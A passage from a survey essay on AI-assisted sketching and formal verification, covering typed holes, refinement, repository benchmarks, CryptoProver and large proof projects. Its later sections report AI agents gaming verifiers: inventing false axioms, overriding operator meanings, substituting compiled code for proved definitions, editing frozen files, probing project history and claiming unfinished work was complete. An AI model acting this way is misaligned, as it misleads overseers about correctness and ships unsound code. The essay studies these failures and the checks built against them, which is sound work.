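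A higher score may include fillings that pass the checker but are of no use to the person in control. Suppose the missing expression determines when a computer may take a lock that only one computer should hold. In TLA+ an expression can refer to the memory of every computer in the system, so a solver or language model could fill the hole with "no other computer holds the lock". A checker would accept this filling because it guarantees that two computers never hold the lock at once. But no real network could run the protocol as written, because a computer can't see another's memory without exchanging messages. A grammar that allows only the computer's own variables and the messages it has received would exclude this filling.

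The grammar is a more natural place for this restriction than the specification, because the specification describes what the system does, not which variables the code may use. A short list of permitted variables also makes the filling quicker to read. Dropping the grammar therefore increases the number of accepted fillings but reduces the person's control over the code, and the count of solved problems doesn't measure that loss.

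### Older models and single queries

Egolf and colleagues deliberately gave the two models no feedback, so the comparison can't show how often GPT-5 would succeed on a second attempt, or how much either model would gain from seeing the counterexamples that a checker produces anyway. They also capped GPT-5's output at 16,384 tokens, including its reasoning, and both models are now old.

In reactive synthesis, newer language models have overtaken solvers. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on all 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition, the source of Egolf and colleagues' 433 problems. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 on the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of counterexamples. The competition's winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 with an hour for each problem. Counterexamples helped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more, raising its total from 1,193 to 1,355. With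 reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123.

*Natural Synthesis* overstates the progress since GPT-5, because its results table counts GPT-5's 229 solutions out of all 1,586 problems when GPT-5 had attempted only 433. GPT-5 solved 53% of the problems it attempted, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5's first attempts. Even these percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the newer test asked for a different hardware language and included problems with no solution. For those, the model had to prove that no solution existed by constructing an environment that defeats every possible controller.

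A model checker, which covers every possible run of a design, confirmed the new solutions, so these are strong results about meeting formal specifications. They suggest that GPT-5's scores on sketches understate what newer models could do. But GPT-5.5 designed each circuit from scratch, without any human-provided structure or an equivalent of the protocol grammars.

### Holes that carry their surroundings

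Other systems combine language models with symbolic tools, which Egolf and colleagues had kept apart. One approach is to give the model better information about the hole. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, did this in Hazel, a programming environment that can work out the type of every hole, meaning the kind of value that has to go there. One of their examples is a painting program in which the user stamps emoji onto a grid. Here it is in shortened form:

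```
type Action = SelectEmoji(Emoji) + StampEmoji(Row, Col) + ClearCell(Row, Col) + ...
updateGrid: (Grid, Row, Col, Emoji) -> Grid

update:     (Model, Action) -> Model  =  ??
```

The programmer asks for the body of `update`. The definitions of `Model` and `Action` may be in other files, and a model given only the last line has to guess them. Hazel looks up both types, then any types mentioned in their definitions, and so on down to basic types such as numbers and text. It also collects the headers of functions that produce something relevant, such as `updateGrid`, and puts all of this into the prompt. If the model's answer contains syntax or type errors, Hazel sends back the error messages and asks for a correction, at most twice.

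Blinn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on five small applications, with 20 attempts at each. In Hazel, an obscure language that GPT-4 barely knew, it passed none of the tests when given only the header and a one-line comment. It passed 12% with the type definitions, 48% with the function headers as well, and 76% after corrections. The pattern was similar in TypeScript, a mainstream language, with scores of 0%, 53%, 73% and 80%. Pasting in all of each application's code worked about as well, which is unsurprising for programs this small, but this would be much harder to do in a large codebase.

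The scores come from older models. The method is still useful for sketching because it requires the filling to be consistent with the surrounding definitions, and the language's type checker detects a filling that isn't. But a filling can have the correct types and still do the wrong thing. In one attempt, GPT-4 wrote code for `ClearCell` that put a heart in the cell instead of emptying it, and the types were correct because a heart is an emoji.

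### Splitting a specification step by step

Refinement uses the specification to guide how holes are filled. A *refinement law* is a rule for replacing a specification with something more concrete, such as two smaller specifications or a line of code. If a law's conditions hold, the replacement allows no behavior that the original ruled out. A program built only by applying such laws meets its specification, but choosing which laws to apply previously required an expert. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) proposed letting a language model choose a law and write the matching code. After repeated failures, the model would go back a step and choose another law.

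In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) give the model less freedom. Their system designs digital circuits, but the model only answers questions about holes and never edits the design. The system turns each answer into a refinement law, and Dafny checks the law's conditions before the system applies it. Their worked example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in registers `a` and `b`. The contract requires the greatest common divisor of `a` and `b` to stay the same throughout.

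The model first proposes an invariant, which reduces the problem from an endless run to a single tick of the circuit's clock. What should happen in that tick is still a hole. The model proposes splitting it into three cases, and Dafny confirms that they cover every possibility. For the case where `a` is larger, the model proposes `a - b` as the next value of `a`, and Dafny confirms that the greatest common divisor doesn't change. The other cases go the same way, and the result is

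```
if a > b        then  next a = a - b
else if a < b   then  next b = b - a
else            do nothing
```

The contract on its own would also accept a circuit that never changed either register. Li and colleagues left progress out of the contract to keep the example short. They handled it separately by having the model supply a quantity, `a + b`, that must shrink until the registers are equal. In a variant, the model's condition requires the sum to shrink on every tick. Dafny finds a counterexample where `a` and `b` are already equal, and the system backtracks and tries something else.

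On 210 benchmark problems without known defects, the refinement method passed the tests on 202 with one Gemini model and 201 with another. When asked for the whole circuit at once, the same models passed on 198 and 200 and used a small fraction of the tokens. Refinement hardly raised the pass rate, but it also produced a proof that each circuit meets its contract and a record that traces each line to a decision and a requirement.

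In nine of the defective problems, the tests contradicted the written requirements, so a design could pass only by departing from the requirements. A rival system that had access to the tests while it worked passed six of the nine with one model and eight with the other. The refinement system, which worked from the requirements, passed none. When Li and colleagues rewrote the requirements to agree with the tests, it overfitted too, as a method that follows its contract should.

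They also used the method to look for gaps in specifications. For each of eight problems with ambiguous requirements, they asked for five different designs, and at least two of the five always behaved differently. This is a practical version of searching a specification for two different results it allows, and it gives the engineer a concrete choice.

Someone writing a classic sketch chooses the program's structure in advance, but in these tests a language model chose it, including whether to divide the circuit into parts. The model also drafted the contract from the English requirements, and Li and colleagues say engineers still have to confirm that contracts capture what people intended. People can inspect the structural choices afterwards in the record, and reading a list of justified decisions is probably easier than working them out from finished code.

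### When the model writes the sketch

Jiang and colleagues built SketchVerify, the system in which a model writes its own sketches, to get better answers from a cheap model. When a model writes 100 programs for the same problem, most of them are variations on a single strategy, and if that strategy is wrong, the extra attempts help little. In SketchVerify, the model writes one sketch for each of K strategies and fills each sketch M times, so K = 2 and M = 5 gives ten candidate programs.

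SketchVerify verifies candidate programs by running them. It discards those that crash, runs the rest on 50 inputs generated by the model, and groups the programs whose outputs agree. It then returns the shortest program from the largest group. SketchVerify has no specification to check the outputs against, so it returns a wrong program when most of the candidates share the same mistake.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the cheapest of three models, SketchVerify solved 92.1%, while 100 ordinary attempts with the same voting rule solved 92.7%. Its advantage appeared only on 19 problems that the model had failed on its first try:

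| Candidates per problem | Solved from ordinary attempts | Solved from sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 of 19 | 11 of 19 (K = 2, M = 5) |
| 100 | 10 of 19 | 15 of 19 (K = 10, M = 10) |

Nineteen problems is a small sample, and a better model makes sketching unnecessary. Gemini 3 Flash, the next model up, solved 17 of the 19 with a single answer per problem, at about 4% of the cost of the 100 sketched candidates. Sketching lowered its score to 14 because it steered the model away from its first choice, which was usually right.

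SketchVerify shows that a model can fill small holes in a structure that is already written, and that committing to a strategy first can help a weak model. But the user has no control over that structure. They could gain some control only by choosing from the list of strategies before the model writes any code, and SketchVerify has no such step. The user instead receives a finished program to review.

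## Tests of AI agents at filling whole modules under fixed specifications

When the contracts are fixed, an agent fills much larger holes than in any of these tests, because it writes every function body and proof. People still decide how to divide the program into functions, but not how each function works.

### Single functions

In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested nine language models on thousands of tasks of this kind, most of which required writing a single function. The best model for each language solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, usually with five attempts per task. The share of tasks solved by at least one of the nine models was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs.

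Agents have since almost solved tasks of this size. In November 2026, *Eureka* (2026) described an agent built on a model that anyone can download. The agent wrote programs for all 77 problems in AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms in Lean, and proved that they met their specifications. On VERINA, a set of 189 short Lean tasks, it proved 188 and refuted the specification of the last.

### From one function to a repository

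Ye and colleagues built Vero (August 2026) to test agents on whole repositories, the sets of files that make up a program or library. Its 43 repositories contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove, or about 63 per repository. Thirty of the repositories come from Python libraries, including one that sorts data and one that handles internet addresses. The other 13 come from projects that people had already verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. Ye and colleagues translated selected parts of each into Lean and reviewed every specification by hand.

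The bank ledger shows how the pieces fit together. Here is its specification again, with the signatures and the agent's part added:

```
people write:
    createAccount : (id, ledger) -> ledger
    accountExists : (id, ledger) -> true or false
    getBalance    : (id, ledger) -> a balance, or nothing

    Spec(impl):   for every id and ledger,
                  if    impl.accountExists(id, ledger) is false
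                  then  impl.getBalance(id, impl.createAccount(id, ledger)) is 0

the agent writes:
    mine        = bodies for the three functions
    a proof of    Spec(mine)
```

`impl` stands for any three functions with the right signatures, so people can write the specification before any code exists. Suppose a ledger is a list of account numbers with their balances, and `getBalance` returns the balance of the first entry that matches. If `createAccount` puts the new entry at the front of the list, the proof is immediate, because the search finds that entry first and its balance is 0. If `createAccount` puts the new entry at the end, the program is still correct, but the agent also has to prove that no earlier entry has the same number. That takes a *lemma*, a smaller theorem that supports the main proof.

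This specification covers three functions at once, and its proof depends on their bodies. A change to `createAccount` in the ledger may break the proof of every specification that mentions that function, whereas an agent could rewrite `root` in the square-root example without changing the proof of `isSquare`.

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and full use of Lean. The grader discarded any edits outside the marked regions. A repository counted as complete only if every specification had an accepted proof. Ye and colleagues also ran a proof-only version, in which the agents received working reference code.

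| Agent | Repositories completed, writing code and proofs | Repositories completed, writing proofs only | Specifications met, writing code and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 2 | 6 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% |

Every agent failed both versions of the same ten repositories. Combining the agents would not have helped, because the weaker ones completed none of the repositories that GPT-5.5 at extra-high reasoning failed in both versions. The time limit probably lowered the two Claude agents' scores, because they were still adding proofs when time ran out.

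### Why the proved specifications did not add up

GPT-5.5's failures were concentrated in a few repositories. It completed 27 repositories, and more than half of its 343 failures came from three others in which it met no specifications. If the failures had been scattered at random, a repository with 63 specifications would have had about one chance in 5,000 of being complete (0.873 to the power 63). Only six of the 16 unfinished repositories were within five specifications of completion.

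One reason for this clustering is that many specifications can depend on the same missing invariant. The clearest case is `piggybank`, a small program that holds money on a blockchain. All four agents, in both versions of the test, proved the same 17 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 concern single calls. For example, one requires that inserting a negative amount fails. The other six concern every state the system can reach or every sequence of events that leads there. One requires the program's recorded balance to equal the money in its account whenever no outgoing payments are pending.

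Checking one call can't establish that, so the agent has to find an invariant for the whole program that every state-changing function preserves. An agent that misses the invariant fails every specification that depends on it, no matter how many times it attempts the individual proofs.

Long chains of lemmas are another obstacle. Ye and colleagues took the repositories that GPT-5.5 had completed in the proof-only version and counted how many layers of lemmas supported each proof. They then checked how the other seven combinations of agent and version had done on the same specifications:

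| Layers of lemmas in GPT-5.5's proof | Met when writing code and proofs | Met when writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 39.1% |

These figures leave out the repositories that GPT-5.5 could not complete, and another proof of the same specification might need fewer layers. The figures are still consistent with the completed runs. In 80 of those 82 runs, the agent wrote a lemma that at least two specifications shared. In completed runs where the agent also had to write the code, lemmas made up a median of 74% of the proof text.

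One such lemma comes from the repository `deposit_sc`, which keeps a running fingerprint of a list of deposits. A specification there requires that adding a batch of deposits gives the same result as adding them one at a time. A direct proof by induction on the length of the batch fails because each step requires that the previous one left the data in a valid state. GPT-5.5 instead proved a stronger claim with five parts, including that the state stays valid and that certain settings never change. This claim was easier to prove because each step could rely on all five parts. The agent wrote 99 lemmas and 6,052 lines of proof to meet the repository's 79 specifications.

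The agents failed 47% of the specifications that required an output to account for every relevant input, which were the hardest group. They failed specifications that called the same function repeatedly about 12 percentage points more often than others in the same repository. Whether a specification mentioned another module made little difference. Splitting a program across files therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, although larger programs may well have more properties that depend on their whole history.

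Agents also rarely reconsidered their code when a proof got stuck. In a repository for polynomial arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a small reference function and then had to prove that the two always agreed. It tried to prove this lemma in 16 scratch files. Copying the reference function's definition into its own code would have made the proof trivial.

In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having agents plan the code and its proof together before writing either. They also built a benchmark from 108 real libraries, with about five functions and five theorems per library. For example, one library stores configuration settings, and one of its theorems states that reading a setting returns the value most recently written. Depending on the model and method, agents solved 9% to 22% of these libraries and 59% to 77% of the single functions in VERINA,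 so the same gap between functions and libraries appears in a separately built test. Joint planning closed only a little of this gap, raising Claude Opus 4.7's score on the libraries from 17.6% to 22.2%.

### Slower programs that were easier to prove

An agent that writes both code and proof can choose an algorithm because it is easy to prove correct. The repository `munkres` solves the assignment problem, which is to match workers with jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast but intricate method that takes 409 lines. Three of the four agents replaced it with 164 lines that try every assignment and keep the one with the lowest total cost. They proved all 19 specifications for their own version. With the reference code, every agent proved only 12, and most of the seven left unproved required the result to have the lowest total cost.

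The replacement always gives a correct answer, but it is too slow for all but small problems. Ten workers can fill ten jobs in about 3.6 million ways. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, a computer checking a billion assignments per second would need about 77 years.

GPT-5.5 made a similar trade in `sortedcontainers`, a library that keeps data in order. The reference code finds an entry by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step and so takes about 20 steps for a million entries. The agent's version checks entries one by one from the start, which is easier to prove because the proof can follow the list. It met all 49 specifications, compared with 24 for the reference code. Other substitutions were much more benign. For example, two agents called Lean's own sorting routine, for which Lean already has the necessary lemmas.

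None of these programs broke a rule, because the specifications covered results but not running time. A person who fixes only the specification leaves everything else to the agent, and the need for a proof pushes the agent toward simple, slow code. This can happen without hostile intent, and tests on small inputs may not reveal it. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *AxDafny* that passing the verifier and passing run-time tests measure different aspects of generated code.

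One remedy is to specify the running time as well. Li, Yang and colleagues had also seen agents meet specifications with exponential-time programs, so for each single-function task they added an instruction naming the expected algorithm or running time. Lean couldn't check these instructions because they were in English. A formal version would need a model of how long each operation takes, which the repositories behind Vero don't provide.

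A person can instead fix the algorithm, as in a classic sketch. Writing the binary search and leaving the agent to prove it would rule out the slow replacement. In Vero, however, fixing the algorithm for `sortedcontainers` produced a fast library with about half of its specifications unproved. When GPT-5.5 was free to choose the algorithm, it produced a slow library but proved every specification.

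### Loopholes around frozen specifications

An AI agent can change what a specification means without editing its text. In Lean, the meaning of a symbol such as `<` depends on a declaration for each data type, and a new declaration with higher priority can override the old one throughout a project. An agent could declare that `<` is true for any two decimal numbers, which would change the meaning of every specification that compares such numbers. Ye and colleagues therefore screen the agent's declarations with fixed rules and have a language model judge some of the suspicious ones, so the trusted base includes that model's judgment.

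During development, they caught an agent using a subtler trick in a repository that finds shortest paths. The agent defined its function as "the answer that the specification describes", which Lean can reason about but cannot run, and then instructed the compiler to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm in its place. The proofs were valid but applied only to the definition, not to the code that would run. That code agreed with the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the substitution. Strengthening the specification would not have helped either, because the definition would have changed with it. The grader now rejects any submission that uses this compiler instruction in the code.

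Strict rules can also exclude honest work. The grader rejected 368 results because their proofs relied on axioms outside the approved list. Most of these proofs checked a finite set of cases by running compiled code, which Lean permits but which makes the proof depend on the compiler being correct. In one repository, GPT-5.5 failed 28 of 53 specifications for this reason.

### Proving that a specification is wrong

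An agent may fail because people have asked for something impossible. Because specifications in Vero apply to any `impl`, an agent can state and prove that no suitable program exists. The grader accepts three kinds of proof that something is wrong:

```
faulty reference code:          the reference functions fail
                                at least one specification

impossible specification:       there is no impl for which Spec(impl) is true

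conflicting specifications:     some impl meets each one separately,
                                but no impl meets all of them
```

Ye and colleagues used this mechanism while building Vero. One repository had a function that decodes Base64, which writes data as ordinary text and uses the character `=` as padding. One specification required the function to recognize `=` as padding, but another required it to reject every character between `9` and `A` in the computer's character table, a range that includes `=`. People had reviewed both specifications, and Lean had accepted both as well-formed. GPT-5.5 proved that no function could satisfy both, and Ye and colleagues excluded `=` from the characters to reject.

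Missing conditions were more common than direct conflicts. Three specifications in another repository required that combining two rows of bits preserve the length of the first. But the result is only as long as the shorter row, so the requirement fails when the second row is shorter. The first attempt to repair four other specifications in that repository was also wrong, and a second agent caught the mistake.

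The mechanism revealed 38 defective specifications in nine of the 43 repositories, and six groups of specifications that conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38, OpenAI's Codex agent found 30, and both found 25. Ye and colleagues repaired them all before measuring the agents' scores. Defective specifications also occur outside large projects. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that its agent proved 160 of VERINA's 189 specifications correct and 23 false.

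A proof of impossibility is far more useful to a person writing specifications than a report that the agent ran out of time, because it identifies which requirement to reconsider. But Kim's result shows that no method can always recognize when no suitable program exists, so an agent may find neither a program nor a proof of impossibility. Such proofs also can't detect a specification that asks for too little, since many programs can meet it.

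### Results from newer models

GPT-5.5 went from completing 2 repositories to completing 27 when Ye and colleagues raised its reasoning setting, so newer models could plausibly complete more. Published results for those models come from other benchmarks, and most involve proving existing code correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved the supplied solutions correct for all 1,007 problems in a set of programming-contest tasks.

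In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents 159 Rust programs with handwritten specifications and allowed 100 tool calls per program. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 89% of the smaller programs but only half of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. GPT-6 Sol proved 19% overall, although it had proved at least nine of ten sampled contest theorems at every reasoning setting in Serbanuta and colleagues' tests. *AutoSpec*'s tighter limit may explain part of that difference. In Claude Opus 5.5's successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems contained almost half of all proof steps. Most of those theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants, which had troubled earlier agents in Vero.

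Newer models rarely fail to prove theorems when the surrounding repository already exists. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proved 99 of 100 theorems from existing Lean repositories without special assistance. Those repositories came with their own definitions and lemmas, whereas an agent working on Vero has to build much of its library itself. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds libraries of theorems for later proofs to reuse.

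In Fang and Xiong's *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent wrote both the code and the proof for a complete project, an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. It produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq in 30 minutes, with no human help after it received the requirements. The program is realistic, but processor instructions are largely independent of one another, so it probably needed fewer shared invariants than Vero's hardest repositories.

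The best agents can now routinely build repositories when no proofs are required. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 built repositories from scratch and scored at or very near 100% on most tasks. Proof is therefore the main obstacle to filling whole modules under fixed specifications, particularly when many functions must preserve the same invariant.

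## Reports from real libraries where contracts and trusted components were frozen

Most published work on real libraries covers only proof. People freeze an existing library's code, and an AI agent writes proofs about it. This is the reverse of sketching, so the results are only indirect evidence about controlling AI-written code.

Freezing the code makes a test of proving ability harder, because the agent can't substitute a slower program that is easier to prove correct, as GPT-5.5 did in Vero.

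### CryptoProver: existing code, AI-written proofs

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues described CryptoProver, a system that steers a coding agent through the verification of cryptographic libraries in Rust. Its main subject was curve25519-dalek, which calculates with points on an elliptic curve and is part of the messaging app Signal. The library splits each large number across several machine words, so a contract has to connect those words to the number they stand for. A simplified contract for addition looks like this:

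```
add(a, b):   ensures  value(add(a, b)) == (value(a) + value(b)) mod p
```

Here `value` converts the machine words into an ordinary whole number, and p is a fixed prime.

People supplied the executable code, the contracts of the public functions, the definitions those contracts use, and a trusted library of arithmetic facts and axioms. They also chose the order in which the agent worked through the modules. The agent wrote the rest, including intermediate specifications, helper lemmas and proofs. The fixed public contracts limit the risk of letting it write specifications. As with `root` and `isSquare`, an intermediate specification that guarantees too little makes the proof of the module above it fail.

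With Claude Fable 5, the agent finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors across the whole library. The proof relies on 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. Claude Opus 4.8 also completed the task, in 62.3 hours and for $856.55. Only 88 of the agent's 196 proof functions also appear among the 235 in the existing human proof, so the agent didn't simply reconstruct that proof.

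The second library, RustCrypto's chacha20, implements a standard cipher that nobody had verified in this form. People translated the published standard into a formal specification and validated it. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover the portable version of the code, but not the faster versions that use a processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once.

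Sun and colleagues also found that it's possible to freeze too much. At first they froze the agent's own intermediate specifications between rounds, and one run stopped with 47 statements unproved. At least two of these were false. Sun and colleagues then let the agent correct its own specifications, while keeping the human contracts frozen. One lemma assumed only that a certain number was below 2^52, which was too weak. After finding a counterexample, the agent assumed instead that the number was exactly 2^44, which is true where the code uses the lemma.

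### The audit of the earlier campaign

CryptoProver's design came out of the earlier campaign, in which the agent added new axioms and broke neighboring modules. The rules against doing so were stated only in its prompt. Sun and colleagues took a human-made proof of curve25519-dalek, removed every proof body and kept the specifications, which left 1,178 statements to prove. After 24 runs, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452 in total, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's checks.

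A manual audit of the whole library found 16 false successes. Eleven "proofs" relied on axioms the agent had invented, and five had broken the proofs of neighboring modules. The most extreme axiom looked roughly like this:

```
compress_correct(point, bytes):   requires  nothing
                                  ensures   bytes == compress(point)
```

According to this axiom, any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point. Applying it to the same point with two different strings implies that the strings are equal, a contradiction like the one in the `Find` contract. Ten of the eleven axioms were false for some inputs. The eleventh was true, but the agent hadn't proved it.

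Verus worked as designed when it accepted the axioms, and the agent judged its success from checks of the module it was working on, which showed neither problem. Sampling might not have helped much either, because a perfect review of 50 randomly chosen results out of the 1,178 would have had about an even chance of missing all 16 false ones.

Every fabrication that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record and drifted toward results it could fake. But in a fresh session, the model restated all 11 properties correctly and proved them for $45.

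### Eight checks that don't depend on the agent

CryptoProver now ignores the agent's account of its own progress. After each round of edits it runs Verus and eight automatic checks.

| Check | A round fails if the agent |
|---|---|
| Admit count | has not reduced the number of placeholders standing in for missing proofs |
| Axiom drift | has added an axiom with a new name |
| Specification drift | has changed the target's contract or definitions by even one byte |
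| Sibling check | has edited a file that no longer verifies, or has broken the surrounding module |
| Tooling drift | has edited the checking system or the verifier's settings |
| History recovery | has read source code from the project's version history, which may contain the human proof |
| Frozen edit | has edited any file marked as frozen |
| Forbidden construct | has added a command that makes Verus accept a claim without proof |

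The axiom check covers only names, so an agent could keep an old name and change the statement behind it. In the main experiments, the frozen-edit check would catch this because the axioms were in frozen files. CryptoProver also takes its snapshot of the contracts and axioms before the agent starts and keeps it where the agent can't access it, so that the agent can't alter both sides of the comparison.

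In one case, the agent edited a frozen file and produced a library that passed Verus completely. CryptoProver rejected the result and restored the file, and the agent succeeded in the next round without the forbidden change.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the same model the same task and written constraints in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, without CryptoProver's checks, search tools or control program. The agent stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17, claiming it had finished. Five compiler errors and two verification errors remained, and a check of the whole library was still running, so the agent's claim wasn't a sound basis for accepting the library. The agent also probed the project's history 38 times and tried to fetch outside material five times, but the sealed environment blocked every attempt. This was a single run, and it removed the search tools and control program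 along with the eight checks, so it can't show how much the checks contributed on their own.

Other projects protect their specifications with a comparator, a program that checks that the statement an agent proved is the one people approved. Axiom used one after its agent proved that circuits for two standard hash functions met their specifications, which people had audited against the published standards. Anthropic used one on a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to confirm that its agents had proved the theorem as Lean's main mathematical library states it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

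A comparator offers no protection if the verifier is faulty. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Rerunning old proofs in a corrected version takes little work compared with producing them, but someone has to know that it's necessary.

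### What the 11.4 hours leave out

The original developers reported that three people took five months to verify curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with their agent's 11.4 hours. The five months are calendar time, and nobody counted the hours worked. The 11.4 hours began only after the agent had the contracts, definitions, trusted library, list of targets and the order in which to work on them. Its files also still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the human version, though only three of those comments described proof strategies.

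Sun and colleagues tuned the prompts and checks on curve25519-dalek itself, and they chose both libraries partly because they were good subjects. They call their results evidence that such proofs are possible, not estimates of how often the method would succeed. The checks block only tricks that someone has anticipated.

The proofs establish that the code computes what its contracts require, but not that the cryptography is secure, that the contracts are adequate, or that an attacker can't learn a secret from the program's timing. One helper in the frozen trusted library, about bit shifts and multiplication, contains the command `assume(false)`, which lets Verus accept any conclusion. The command is a stopgap until Verus's standard library supports the real proof. Both the agent's proof and the human one use this helper.

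### 123 libraries: existing code, AI-written proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The project used open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, meaning it runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that passes the generated input to the library.

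These tests already existed, which solved most of the problem of writing specifications. The project converted them automatically into claims about all inputs up to a limit, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report:

```
fuzz test:   for each generated input,            the program does not crash
proof:       for every input smaller than 64 MB,  the program exits normally
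```

Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries exit normally, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines as exiting without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point.

This specification is so weak that an image decoder could satisfy it by returning a black square for every file. That hardly matters for an established library, because years of use have shown that it decodes images, and the remaining worry is that a malicious file could make it crash or corrupt memory. But an AI agent asked to write a new decoder under the same contract could satisfy it with an empty function. The method therefore doesn't carry over to AI-written code unless people also specify what the code should do. The project did prove one stronger result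 of this kind, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard.

The code wasn't completely frozen either, because attempts to prove it safe kept turning up bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The change list on zlib's home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, credits Theorem with finding that one function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. The overflow required a header with an invalid window size, followed by a call to one of two other functions. A valid proof would not cover this bug if its entry point never called either of those two functions.

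The proofs concern compiled machine code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. They rely on a model of Linux and RISC-V, and they don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries that load while a program is running, or faulty hardware. Most people also run these libraries on other processors. A mistake in the source code would usually affect every compiled version, but a compiler error specific to Intel processors would not appear in the RISC-V version Claude checked.

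### An x86 program: existing code, proofs by models and experts

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a compiled Linux program for x86, the design behind Intel and AMD processors. The proof follows the program's exact instructions from launch to exit. It comes from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12. People guided the work, and AI models helped build the proof.

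Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before a program reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc runs a long start-up routine. This routine calls a function that compares two pieces of text. The heavily optimized version for Intel-style processors has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent function in musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V.

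The theorem covers every run, but its guarantee depends on how far the run gets. If the program reaches `main`, it must finish in a specified way. If it crashes or gets stuck during start-up, the theorem only limits what it may have done by then, such as what it has printed. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, although running it once would reveal the problem.

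The proof also assumes that every request to the kernel for memory succeeds, that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and that the processor is the same model as in Zellic's test machine. The last assumption matters because glibc picks its text-comparison function to suit the processor, so the same program may execute instructions that the proof doesn't cover on a computer with a different processor.

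### Signal: existing code, AI-written proofs

Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to try to prove more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that its agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the level of machine instructions. Schock (2026) writes in *AlphaProof Code* that experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs in Lean, and the work took four weeks.

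DeepMind verified a small program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million for the study.

DeepMind also tested whether its specification could detect a real fault by restoring two bugs, both already fixed by Signal, in a separate copy of the code. Both times, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. An empty specification would not have exposed either bug. Two known bugs are a small sample, but this kind of test takes little work and would have caught many of the empty specifications described earlier, such as the one that accepted 0 as the largest number in a list.

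Schock also reports that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If that includes the Lean code, 1% of 6.5 million lines is 65,000 lines, as long as many complete programs. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) notes that DeepMind has published its proof files, so outsiders can at least examine them.

### A Python interpreter: AI-written code and proof

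The study by Anthropic and Theorem also includes a case much closer to sketching with fixed contracts. OpenNET reports that the study produced a new interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python, along with a Verus proof that it behaves like CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

That behavior is hard to define. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A verifier can't check against that directly and needs a formal set of rules, which may be wrong.

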